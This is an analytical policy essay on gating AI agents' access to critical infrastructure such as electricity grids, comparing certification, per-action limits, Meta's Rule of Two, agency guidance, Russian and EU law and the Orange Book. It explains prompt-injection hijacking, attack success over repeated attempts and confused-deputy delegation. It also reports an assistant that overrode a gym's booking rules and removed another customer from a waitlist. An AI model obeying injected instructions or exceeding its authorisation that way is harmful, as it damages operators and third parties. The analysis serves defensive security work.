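Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Even so, the results count against giving an agent a single grade. Fable 5.1 is the most capable of the three models and did worst. If every attempt against it with probes had carried the same 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts on each scenario would have broken about 98% of them. The attacker broke 18 of the 40 (45%), so the successes must have clustered in certain scenarios. Resistance evidently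 varies a great deal with the job, and an overall grade would hide that.

A score can also change while the model stays the same. When Opus 5 launched, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attackers had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card puts the same model at 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, which probably explains most of the rise. Fable 5.1 already has a successor, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

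Results for agents that use a web browser are more encouraging. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But much of the protection may come from software around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attack attempts against the earlier Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. A certificate for the model alone would therefore be weak evidence of how safe a distributor's agent is.

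Low success rates help less when an attacker can keep trying. Let *s* be the chance that one hostile note succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* notes succeeds is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each malicious note has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent, an attacker who sends fifty has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who sends a thousand has a 63% chance. A better model lowers the chance per note, and a certifier could try to measure it. A limit on each action reduces the harm when an attack succeeds, even if the attacker uses a method that nobody has tested. If the controller rejects any command that would cut off more than 200 homes, no single command from a hijacked agent can black out a district. The attacker could still send many small commands, so the controller would also need to limit their total effect.

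### How an uncertified agent borrows access

An agent doesn't need a certificate if it can get a certified agent to act for it. Suppose a contractor's uncertified scheduling agent asks the distributor's certified agent to isolate a cable on Tuesday morning. The request seems reasonable, so the distributor's agent sends the command under its own identity. The grid controller and anyone who later reads the log see only the certified agent.

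Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners describe a version with only one agent. A company gives an agent broad write access to install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, and it destroys records that might have exposed an intruder.

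One of the rules for stage-gated access would cap an agent's tier when it works for a less trusted one. But the software has to recognise the request as delegation, and a request can arrive as a calendar entry or a line in a work order. OpenAI recommends that each task have its own token, bound to the user or system that started it and to a permitted purpose. The agent then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that cover one resource and one action. With that information, the grid controller could allow only the actions in

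*R* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*

where *R* is what the requester may ask for, *G* is what the agent may do and *T* is what the task needs. The contractor's scheduling agent has no switching commands in *R*, so it cannot obtain one through the distributor's agent, however high that agent's grade.

This rule is stricter than it looks if *R* covers only what requesters could do themselves, because many agents are useful for doing things that the people asking cannot. A customer is not allowed to edit the billing database, for example, but should be able to ask an agent to correct an address. The company would have to add such requests to *R* one by one, and each addition gives an attacker another possible route.

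### Advising an operator and operating a switch

A company can usually restore a damaged database from a backup, but a wrong switching command can injure a repair crew or destroy a transformer, and restoring the power doesn't undo that harm. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners therefore distinguish AI that advises an operator from AI that controls equipment directly.

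When AI gives advice, the agencies suggest that companies put its recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. An engineer would review a proposed switching plan much as they would review a colleague's. When AI acts directly on the controls, the agencies urge caution, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points at which a person has to intervene. A familiar safeguard of this sort is a fixed interlock that prevents an earthed line from being energised, which works the same way for a newly installed agent as for one with ten years without an incident.

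Timing also limits what the agent can usefully do. Protective equipment has to disconnect a short circuit within a fraction of a second. A language model may take several seconds to answer, and an engineer takes longer still, so conventional automation has to handle such events. Moving load between circuits before the evening peak is slower work, which leaves time for the agent to suggest a plan and for an engineer to check it.

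The agencies use the Purdue Model, a standard map of industrial networks, to show where AI tends to fit. Field devices such as sensors are at level 0, and business networks are at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at the business levels, perhaps on data exported from the control network. The distributor's agent would then have no path to a switch.

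An agent that only gives advice can still cause harm. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They may also miss a danger because the AI missed it. If an engineer approves every recommendation without checking, the agent effectively controls the equipment.

There is also no suitable standard for certifying an agent for switching. According to the agencies, current international standards for AI are broadly designed for office IT, and AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The agencies do recommend testing in steps, first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in live operation. The operator learns from these tests whether a system suits a particular plant,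 a narrower finding than a general grade.

### What governments and security groups advise on agents

The joint guidance on AI agents that CISA (2026), ASD and other agencies released on 1 May 2026 is based on least privilege. The agencies also advise owners to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and to check identity and authorisation again at every request. Under the guidance, a person must approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions count as high-impact.

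One of their scenarios shows why a single check at the start is not enough. A company grants a customer-support agent permissions when the agent starts up. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component connected to the agent. The old permissions still apply, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

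The guidance advises deploying agents incrementally, which ASD (2026) repeated in July, and recommends trust scores that fall when an agent behaves unusually. The agencies therefore see some value in an agent's track record, but they are much less confident about tests. They write that many methods for evaluating agents are still evolving, and that the gaps make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

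Security practitioners have reached similar conclusions. In December 2025, OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. According to Microsoft's summary of the first three risks, an attacker could redirect an agent's goals through injected instructions, get it to misuse legitimate tools, or exploit trust and credentials it has received from others. In all three, the attacker benefits from access the agent already has, so an agent with a higher certificate would be a more valuable target.

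According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP adds a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. This goes further than least privilege. The distributor might satisfy least privilege by giving its agent switching rights only in the one district where it needs them, and still decide that the agent doesn't need to use them without asking.

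Agents can also exceed their instructions when nobody has attacked them. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked classes for its user at an Australian gym. It changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A booking system that stopped one customer's agent from changing another customer's place would have prevented the removal, whichever agent made the request.

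### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the case against prompt injection into a rule that a developer can apply without knowing anything about an agent's record. The rule concerns three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of something or communicate with the outside.

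Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three capabilities: receiving messages that could be poisoned, accessing something worth attacking, and sending data out or making a change. An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. An attack through a poisoned message generally requires all three.

The distributor's agent has all three properties if it reads contractors' notes (A), sees live grid data (B) and operates switches (C). The company could remove A by letting the agent read only notes from sources the company has verified. It could remove B by connecting the agent to a simulated grid, where an attack would do no damage. Or it could remove C by having an engineer approve every switching command.

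At the top access tier, operating a real switch already involves both a sensitive system and a change of state, so the rule bars an agent that does this unsupervised from reading anything an outsider could have written. This is a severe restriction for a company that depends on contractors, and an attacker with a stolen staff password could still get a false note to the agent.

Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change breaks the attacker's chain. For example, a research agent might browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The agent may still have hostile text in its context when it reads those files, but it can no longer send them anywhere.

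The rule applies regardless of an agent's maturity, although Meta presents it as a temporary measure until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta does not say what attack success rate would count as reliable. The 18 scenarios that the adaptive attacker broke with probes in place suggest that even an agent with a 1.0% rate within 15 attempts is not close to that point, though a supporter of certification could argue that it is.

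Meta also says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. An agent that reads only verified notes could satisfy the rule and still misjudge the load on a cable and black out a street. To guard against that, the distributor needs evidence that the agent is good at its job.

### Using grades and limits together

Even if the controller checks every action, someone has to decide which systems may request actions. A distributor would be unwise to let an untested chatbot repeatedly propose switching operations, even with an engineer approving each one, because bad proposals take up the engineer's time and some may get through. If the company were choosing between two agents, it would want to know how each had performed. NIST's zero-trust standard allows this, since a decision point may consider a requester's past behaviour.

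The Agentic Trust Framework, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, already combines grading the system with limiting each action. Besides promotion levels and a list of permitted resources, it requires a list of permitted actions, a maximum number of operations per period, and limits on the impact of each action and on the total impact. One suggested job for an agent that acts without prior approval is processing customer refunds. If a company limited each refund to £50 but set no limit on the total, a hijacked agent could pay out £50,000 in a thousand refunds. A daily limit of £1,000 would stop it after twenty refunds that day.

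Supporters of the two approaches still disagree about whether a good record can ever remove the need for approval. The framework removes it for Principals, whose suggested jobs include self-healing infrastructure. ASD and its partners advise human approval before every high-impact action, even for agents with long clean records. If an engineer spends three minutes on each of 100 requests a day, these checks take five hours daily. After a year without a bad request, managers will probably want to drop the checks, and a certificate would give them a reason to do so.

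The evidence from prompt injection supports the agencies' case for requiring approval of the highest-harm actions, because a year of good switching decisions does little to protect a system against the next hostile note. The case is weaker for actions that are easy to reverse and tightly limited, such as small refunds.

Some companies hope to replace the human approver with software. Anthropic's coding tool now defaults to a mode in which a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions, and Meta is researching oversight agents for the same purpose. This could make it practical to check every action. But the company would then have to test and grade the reliability of the checking software, which is itself an AI system.

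Limits on actions also protect data less well than they protect switches. OpenAI points out that an agent has already read sensitive records by the time its outgoing message comes up for approval, and that it may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. Each query of household meter data might look harmless, while a thousand together reveal when a family is away. A controller can cap the number of queries, but useful analysis may need thousands. The distributor would therefore have to rely more on choosing which agents may read the records.

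## The case against making a certificate the condition of access

The third camp opposes any rule that denies all access to an agent without a certificate. A distributor could impose such a rule even if it already limits every command its agent sends. Members of this camp may welcome tests, and even published grades, as information for a grid operator to weigh. But requiring a certificate costs developers money, delays access for defenders, and means that whoever issues the certificates can refuse them for reasons other than safety.

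### Who can afford to be certified

Suppose an audit costs $450,000, the middle of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest level. A developer with 300 customers can recover the cost by charging each of them $1,500, but a developer with three customers has to charge each of them $150,000, even though its agent may be just as safe. If every major change to the agent requires a new audit, the developer has to pay for one each time.

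Large firms also collect evidence faster. Suppose a gate requires 3,650 substation-days of clean operation at the stage below. A firm with agents at ten substations needs a year, and a firm with agents at a thousand needs less than four days. Researchers are worse off than either firm because they have no sales to pay for an audit and may need access before they can produce any evidence. For example, a university group needs live grid data to study how agents misread it, but a strict rule would deny that data to the group's uncertified agent. An open-source agent may have no company to apply for a certificate.

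Requiring a certificate can also hurt the distributor. If only two firms can afford certification, they can charge more, and neighbouring networks will tend to run the same agent. A single flaw could then cause errors on all of them during the same storm. A country might be safer with ten mediocre agents that have different faults than with the same good agent in all ten control rooms.

*Закон об ИИ в России*, a law-firm commentary on Russia's draft AI law of March 2026, predicted that the planned gate would create a new barrier to entry and consolidate the market around a few large companies. After the State Duma passed a revised text in July, AEB's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a legal alert on competition, warned that developers of the favoured models could count as dominant firms under Russian competition law. Much of the barrier to entry is unrelated to certificates,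 though, because anyone building a large model already needs heavy investment, computing power, electricity and data.

Supporters of certification can reply that the price depends on what the certifier checks. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that bringing a high-risk system worth €170,000 into line with the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying it another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's price, which a small firm could bear. The estimate covers one system and its paperwork, while Brundage and colleagues price an audit of a leading AI company, so the two figures would be expected to differ. Both are forecasts.

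A government could also pay for the testing, or let researchers work without a certificate on a simulated grid with invented customers. But it cannot easily make certification both cheap and demanding. A fee of €7,500 buys perhaps two weeks of a specialist's time, which would produce very little evidence on which to trust a system with switching commands. The developer, the taxpayer or the distributor would have to pay for the rest of the testing.

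### Waiting while attackers carry on

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic hacking frameworks, which are programs that let AI agents carry out an attack. Developers designed these frameworks for authorised security testing, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

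None of these attackers applies for a certificate. A gate therefore slows only the side that obeys it, and the delay has a price that a distributor can estimate. Let *a* be the monthly chance of a serious intrusion, *L* the loss it would cause and *e* the share of intrusions that a defensive agent would stop. Waiting *m* months for the agent's certificate costs

*a* × *e* × *L* × *m*

Suppose the chance of an intrusion is 2% a month, the loss from one is £5 million and the agent would stop a quarter of them. Each month of waiting then costs the distributor an expected £25,000. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the agent itself would cause a £20 million blackout, and that the certifier's tests would catch half of such agents. The tests are then worth £100,000, so the distributor gains by waiting only if they take less than four months. These numbers are invented, but the distributor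 cannot do this calculation with real ones unless the certifier publishes a deadline.

Frequent releases make the wait for certification a bigger problem. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 in November. If developers release a version every two months and certification takes four, a certified agent is two versions behind on its first day. Slow evaluations were also a common complaint about the Orange Book. An old version may be adequate for forecasting demand, but it is a more serious handicap against an attacker who upgrades on the day of release.

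Supporters of gating can, however, cite the NCSC's account in reply. According to Martin, the agency noted that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The problem was that organisations had failed to do the basics. A company can install patches, remove old accounts and turn on two-step login without giving an AI agent control of anything.

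Much of the defensive work that does use AI also needs no privileged access. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. Linux is open source, so an agent with the lowest certificate, or none, can search its code for flaws, and the distributor's machines benefit once they are patched, even though the agent never had access to them.

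The objection is stronger for work on the distributor's own systems. An agent has to read the company's internal settings to find a forgotten account with administrator rights. It may also have to disconnect a machine overnight, before staff are awake, to stop an intruder. But an agent that disconnects the wrong machine could cut the control room off from its substations, causing the harm the intruder intended. Delaying defensive work can harm people, but so can an agent's mistakes with privileged commands. The case for giving access without a certificate is good when the agent reads a copy of the settings and proposes repairs, but poor when it can shut down live equipment.

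### Letting defenders in early

Since 2025, some security researchers have argued for "differential access", which means shaping who gets AI with advanced hacking skills so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk tools to everybody, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous by default to all but a few selected defenders. They would select defenders based on how securely each could use the model and how much society depends on that defender. The proposal shares a worry with the objection from delay. Withholding capable AI from defenders may leave them exposed without keeping it from attackers, who can use open models just behind the leading ones or steal the leading ones.

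This rule, like Toh and Jain's tiers, governs who may use a model, so a vetted distributor would still have to decide whether to let the model read its network settings or disconnect a machine.

A stage-gated scheme could borrow the idea by adding a provisional certificate for defensive work. The certificate might let an uncertified agent examine a copy of the distributor's network for 90 days, with no connection to the live system, while the certifier completes its tests. The distributor would get most of the early warning with little risk of a blackout, though the copy itself would be valuable to a thief.

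Early access can also be too expensive for small organisations. Developers expect more security from users of more dangerous models, so a national grid company qualifies easily but a small rural utility, which probably needs the help more, may not. Supporters of differential access recognise this and suggest that developers work through security firms that serve many small organisations. A firm with one certified agent could then protect fifty utilities that could not afford certification themselves, although a flaw in that agent could expose all of them.

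### Building resilience instead

Some critics would focus on surviving failures, whatever their cause. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience. For the distributor, that could mean spare transformers, offline backups and staff who can still run the network by hand. These help after an attack by an AI agent, a mistake by the distributor's own agent or a flood.

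Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

That claim is about where effort is scarce, and it has limited bearing on gating. If resilience is neglected, the next million pounds may do more good spent on backup generators than on a certification office. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A certifier will naturally test what it can mark, such as whether the agent picks the correct circuit in a simulated overload. A real storm with a flooded substation and two missing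 crews is open-ended, so a good mark could overstate how ready the agent is. Neither point means that a distributor should give switching commands to an agent nobody has tested.

The expected-harm example from the case for staged access shows how far resilience can replace a gate. With a harm of 100 in the top tier, starting low reduced expected harm by 7.9 per system. If better backups cut the top-tier harm to 20, expected harm is 0.10 × 20 = 2 under open access and 0.1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.5 under staged access. The gate then reduces expected harm by only 1.5 per system, and it stops being worthwhile once the delay loses about 1.7 in benefits per harmless system, compared with 8.8 before.

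An electricity distributor that can recover quickly from faults can be less strict about which AI systems it gives access to. But this resilience takes years to build, and it can't undo some harms, such as the death of an engineer who touches a line that an agent has switched on.

### Russia's trusted models, from draft to law

Russia is a test of the third objection because its government wrote a gate into a draft law and then changed the gate's purpose. The country already restricted ordinary software on critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which sectors such as energy and banking depend. The rules under Law 325-FZ of July 2025 took effect on 1 March 2026. According to *Требования к программному обеспечению и моделям искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a review by the law firm KKMP, they require this software to be listed either in the general register of Russian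 software or in a new register for programs that companies write for their own use.

Another register lists "trusted" software. Trusted programs get the highest purchasing priority at the most important facilities, those classed as "significant" under Russian law. KKMP's lawyers conclude that a bidder without trusted status effectively loses whenever a trusted alternative exists. Operators of these facilities must also move to trusted combinations of hardware and software by 1 January 2030.

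The draft AI law of 18 March 2026 would have extended the idea to models. Within critical infrastructure, its requirement to use only trusted models would have applied directly only to significant facilities belonging to state bodies, institutions and enterprises. According to KKMP, security checks under FSB and FSTEC requirements would have covered vulnerabilities, undeclared functions and resistance to outside interference. The model would also have had to process data only in Russia and meet quality requirements for its sector.

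The quality requirements came closest to testing whether a model could do its job, but they were also the least developed. *Закон об ИИ в России* points out that there was no common standard, and that nobody had explained how a developer would prove the quality of a model used in several sectors. A developer might have had to satisfy the energy ministry and the central bank separately for the same model.

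Soluyanov (2026), in *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that in May the revised draft still allowed foreign AI systems to qualify as trusted if they met information security requirements, although trusted models had to operate within Russian jurisdiction. The government then removed the trusted category, the only certificate in the bill based mainly on security and quality, before the Duma voted.

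The two categories that survived, sovereign and national models, are defined mainly by who made the model. The developer of either must be under Russian control, with the state or Russian citizens without a second nationality holding more than half of the votes. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the developer of a sovereign model must be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components under an open-source licence.

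Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the signed text of Law No. 243-FZ appeared on the official portal on 26 July. The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but its most important part, the provisions on sovereign and national models, has yet to begin. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) gives the start date for those provisions as 1 March 2027. Systems already in operation have until September 2032 to adapt, according to Denuo.

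Prime minister Mikhail Mishustin confirmed on 6 October that the government would decide when critical infrastructure may use only sovereign or national AI models (Парламентская газета, *Кабмин определит случаи для использования только суверенных моделей ИИ*, 2026). Seven weeks later, the government had still not settled the rules. The digital ministry favours compulsory use of these models in education, healthcare, public administration and critical infrastructure, with some exceptions (Antipov, *Российский ИИ по обязанности. Минцифры назвало четыре сферы, где хочет ужесточить правила*, 2026). Large companies object that free open models are sometimes better than Russian ones. Digital minister Maksut Shadaev expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to register in spring 2027.

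Draft rules published in late November describe how a developer would get the status. According to Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026), the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would first check that the model complies with the law and fits the "cultural context". The ministry would then review the application and send it to the security bodies for approval, and a government commission would make the final decision. The draft thus brings security officials back into the process to approve applications, but the published outline does not list the vulnerability checks that trusted models would have faced.

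### Testing safety and testing origin

Safety and origin requirements differ in how they treat two copies of the same model, one from a firm in Kazan and one from a firm in Toronto. A safety test gives both copies the same result, but an origin test passes one and fails the other, even though they would send identical commands to a substation.

| Certificate | Requirements about safety or quality | Requirements about origin or control |
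|---|---|---|
| Trusted software (in force) | Testing at an accredited centre; repair of published vulnerabilities within 30 days | Russian developer; no payments abroad for rights or development; updates only from servers in Russia |
| Trusted model (March draft, dropped) | Security checks under FSB and FSTEC requirements; sector quality standards | Data processing only in Russia |
| Sovereign or national model (from March 2027) | Security measures, operating rules and safety documentation, as duties of the developer | Russian-controlled developer; Russian-owned data centres in Russia |

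A third kind of test requires sovereign and national models to respect traditional values, which has no obvious bearing on whether a model can operate a power grid safely.

Origin can matter to safety, because a foreign supplier could switch off a cloud service during a conflict or hide a harmful change in an update. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko defends the law on the first of these grounds. He says in *Зампред Григоренко* (Фещук, 2026) that the law bans nothing, and that Russian-only rules belong in fields where the country needs a guarantee that nobody will disconnect it. Any government that has seen sanctions cut off software supplies will take that risk seriously, and a distributor in a small country might reasonably worry about American or Chinese suppliers for the same reason.

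The argument works best against models that run on a supplier's servers and is much weaker against an open model that the distributor has downloaded, because the developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine. The digital ministry seems to accept this to some extent. Antipov reports that the ministry would let organisations with a sovereign model also run an open foreign model, partly to compare the results. This would be a strange exception to make for critical infrastructure if officials thought that foreign models were dangerous in themselves.

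Origin rules may not keep out foreign influence. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe found that every major Russian model it examined except Sberbank's GigaChat was built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex says in its documentation that it started training from Qwen's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The law allows such components in a national model. If Qwen's weights contained a hidden flaw, a Russian model built on them could inherit it and still meet every ownership requirement. GigaChat, the only one that might count as sovereign, failed some fairly basic tasks in the same tests.

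Another gap is that the law covers only general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. Denuo notes that this leaves out specialised systems and traditional machine learning. A small program trained only to operate circuit breakers would need no sovereign or national status, while a large chatbot that drafts the distributor's letters might, even though the program is probably the greater risk to the grid.

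Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, told bne IntelliNews that the law was "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex. She also lobbies for other Russian software firms, which gives her a reason to resent those two companies. The text supports her complaint about security better than the one about monopoly, because the safety certificate did disappear but nobody yet knows who will register. Shadaev argues that the requirements are not excessive and that the ministry wants more models and continued competition. The register in spring 2027 will be an early test of that.

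In March, a Russian grid operator could expect a gate based largely on security checks, but by July the law provided for one based largely on ownership. The change came because business had objected to the burden and officials wanted to support domestic developers, not because of new evidence about the safety of AI. The same registers and approvals could be used to check security or to favour domestic developers. Supporters of gating can fairly say that Russia's experience doesn't show that safety tests fail, since Russia dropped its test before trying it, but it does show how easily a government can keep a gate and replace the test.

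### The European Union's lighter gate

The EU's AI Act covers much of the same infrastructure without making access depend on an outside certifier. Its high-risk list includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Article 43, the provider of such a system, usually its developer, checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, a procedure called internal control. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. Authorities can investigate after the system is on the market.

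A company from outside the EU has to appoint a representative there, but it faces the same technical requirements as a European one. The Act also partly answers the objection from delay. Under its preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, so a distributor's intrusion detector would fall outside this category.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. Until then, a European distributor can install a switching agent that nobody has assessed under these rules.

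Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and it gives no official the power to keep a rival's product out. But it provides no independent evidence, which is most of what supporters of staged access want from a certificate. A developer that has misunderstood how its agent fails will probably repeat the mistake in its assessment. The EU's approach is better suited to an agent that advises an engineer than to one that operates switches alone.

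### Who decides if the certifier does not

Supporters of certification also answer the fear of political control by arguing that somebody always decides what an AI system may access. Without a public gate, the decision falls to the distributor's managers, who may be under pressure to cut staff, or to a vendor whose default settings give its own products the widest access. A small developer that loses a contract this way gets no explanation and cannot appeal. A public certifier can at least publish its criteria and defend its refusals in court.

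Governments can also take part without holding a veto. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's report from Washington, describes an American executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release. A developer can decline, so officials cannot use the review alone to exclude it. But a voluntary review can become a condition if, for instance, public buyers start to require it.

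The design of the gate affects how easily officials can misuse it. A certifier could test agents without knowing who made them, and an applicant could get provisional access to low-harm systems if the certifier missed a deadline. An appeal court can check whether two agents faced the same vulnerability tests and were marked by the same standard. It would have much more trouble reviewing a finding that a model does not fit the cultural context.

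## An earlier trial: the United States military's graded computers, 1983–1999

From 1983, the United States military used a scheme similar to stage-gated access, but for ordinary computers rather than AI systems. Government evaluators assigned each product to a class, and a computer needed a higher class to hold more sensitive data if people without clearance for that data were also using it. Experienced security researchers wrote the criteria, which were public. Even so, few products reached the upper classes, and an international standard replaced the scheme in 1999.

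### Why the military graded computers

Until the late 1960s, agencies could process secrets on a computer in a locked vault, one batch at a time. Shared computers, with many people logged in at once, made secrets harder to protect. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which mostly moved ordinary cargo and passengers but occasionally had to keep a mission secret. By 1970 the command wanted to handle those missions on a mainframe that people without security clearances would also use. An expert panel had just concluded that existing technology could not make such sharing safe.

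The Department of Defense first paid contractors to build secure systems, but one of the main projects lost its funding in 1976. The department then turned to publishing criteria and letting commercial manufacturers build products to meet them. A new centre at the National Security Agency would evaluate the products free of charge. The criteria appeared in August 1983 in a book with an orange cover, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued this Orange Book as a formal standard in December 1985. Lipner reviewed the text before publication. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* is another insider's account, by Schaefer, who helped write the criteria as the centre's chief scientist.

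### From class D to class A1

The table gives the main requirement of each class and the products envisioned for it when a draft circulated in 1982.

| Class | Main requirement | Example from 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; the product failed to meet any higher class | None |
| C1 | Users can keep others from reading or destroying their files | Unix |
| C2 | The system also identifies each user and records what they do | RACF, an IBM security add-on |
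| B1 | Data carries sensitivity labels, which the system enforces | GCOS, a Honeywell operating system |
| B2 | The labels cover everything in the system, under a formal security policy | Multics, a shared system from MIT and Honeywell |
| B3 | A tamper-proof core, simple enough to analyse, checks every access | A planned redesign of Multics |
| A1 | As B3, with mathematical verification of the design | SCOMP, a Honeywell system |

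In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 upwards, the system enforces the security labels, whatever the owner wants. Suppose an officer with a Top Secret clearance runs a program that contains hidden malicious code. On a C2 computer, the program could copy the officer's files to a place where anyone can read them. A B1 computer would block the copy, because a program reading Top Secret data may not write to a file with a lower label. Like a limit on an AI agent's actions, this protection doesn't depend on anyone detecting the attack.

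An A1 system has the same functions as a B3 system and differs only in having stronger evidence that its design is correct. The last step up the scale therefore increased a computer's maturity but not its capability.

### The risk index

A class showed how far the military could trust a computer, but not which data it could hold. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), known as the Yellow Book, supplied a formula for that:

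risk index = highest data sensitivity − lowest user clearance

Unclassified data has a rating of 0, Confidential data 2, Secret data 3 and Top Secret data 5. The gap between Secret and Top Secret is wider because the loss of Top Secret data would cause "exceptionally grave" damage to national security, compared with "serious" damage for Secret data. Special categories of information can raise the rating to 7. A user with no clearance has a rating of 0, and one with a Secret clearance has a rating of 3. When every user is cleared for everything on the computer, the index is 0.

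| Risk index | Example | Class required, open environment | Class required, closed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secret data, user with Confidential clearance | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | Top Secret data, user with Secret clearance | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | Secret data, uncleared user | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | Top Secret data, uncleared user authorised to see sensitive unclassified information | A1 | B3 |
| 5 | Top Secret data, uncleared user | None sufficient | See below |

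Secret data with an uncleared user gives 3 − 0 = 3, which requires class B3 in an open environment but only B2 in a closed one. An environment is closed if the people who write and maintain its applications have sufficient clearance (at least Secret for this data) and strict control of changes keeps malicious code out. Otherwise it is open. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) explains that the main danger from applications in a closed environment is an honest mistake that somebody might exploit, and that B2 computers greatly reduce this danger.

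Top Secret data with an uncleared user gives a risk index of 5 − 0 = 5, and no class was sufficient for that in an open environment. The centre considered the necessary protection beyond the technology of the time, so the owner would have to rely on other measures, such as physical security. The Yellow Book's table lists no adequate class for a closed environment either, although the rationale of the same date accepts A1 there. A scheme for AI systems might likewise need to withhold some kinds of access from every system, whatever its certification. Safety decisions in industrial plants, for which CISA advises against using language models, would fit this category.

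The Yellow Book defines a user as anyone who receives the computer's output or supplies its input, unless a responsible person reliably reviews that material. For example, a computer with Secret data and users cleared to Confidential has an index of 1 and needs class B1. If it sends an unreviewed report to somebody without clearance, the index rises to 3 and B1 is no longer enough. Under the same definition, a contractor who types notes into the electricity distributor's maintenance log would be a user of its AI agent. The agent would have to be safe enough for the least trusted contractor, however carefully the distributor chose its own engineers.

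The DoD Computer Security Center acknowledged that risk also depends on how critical the computer's mission is, how much its owner needs it to keep running and how severe the threat is. It left these factors out of the formula because it could not apply them as uniformly as the index. For a computer that operates a power grid, these factors would probably matter more than who can read its files.

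In *An Approach to Determining Computer Security Requirements for Navy Systems*, Landwehr and Lubbes (1985) criticised a draft of the formula for ignoring what users can make a computer do. A person who can only receive reports has fewer ways to attack it than one who can write and run programs. Their method therefore adds 1 to 3 points for each of three factors: the user's terminal, the connection and the commands available.

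Landwehr and Lubbes tested their method on a navy system that tracked ships. The data had the top rating of 7, and some subscribers had only Secret clearances, so the index was 4 and the Yellow Book would have required class A1 in an open environment. But these subscribers could only receive reports, on simple terminals over a one-way link. Their access scored the minimum of 3 points, and Landwehr and Lubbes concluded that B2 was enough. If the subscribers had been able to run their own programs over a direct connection, the method would have required A1.

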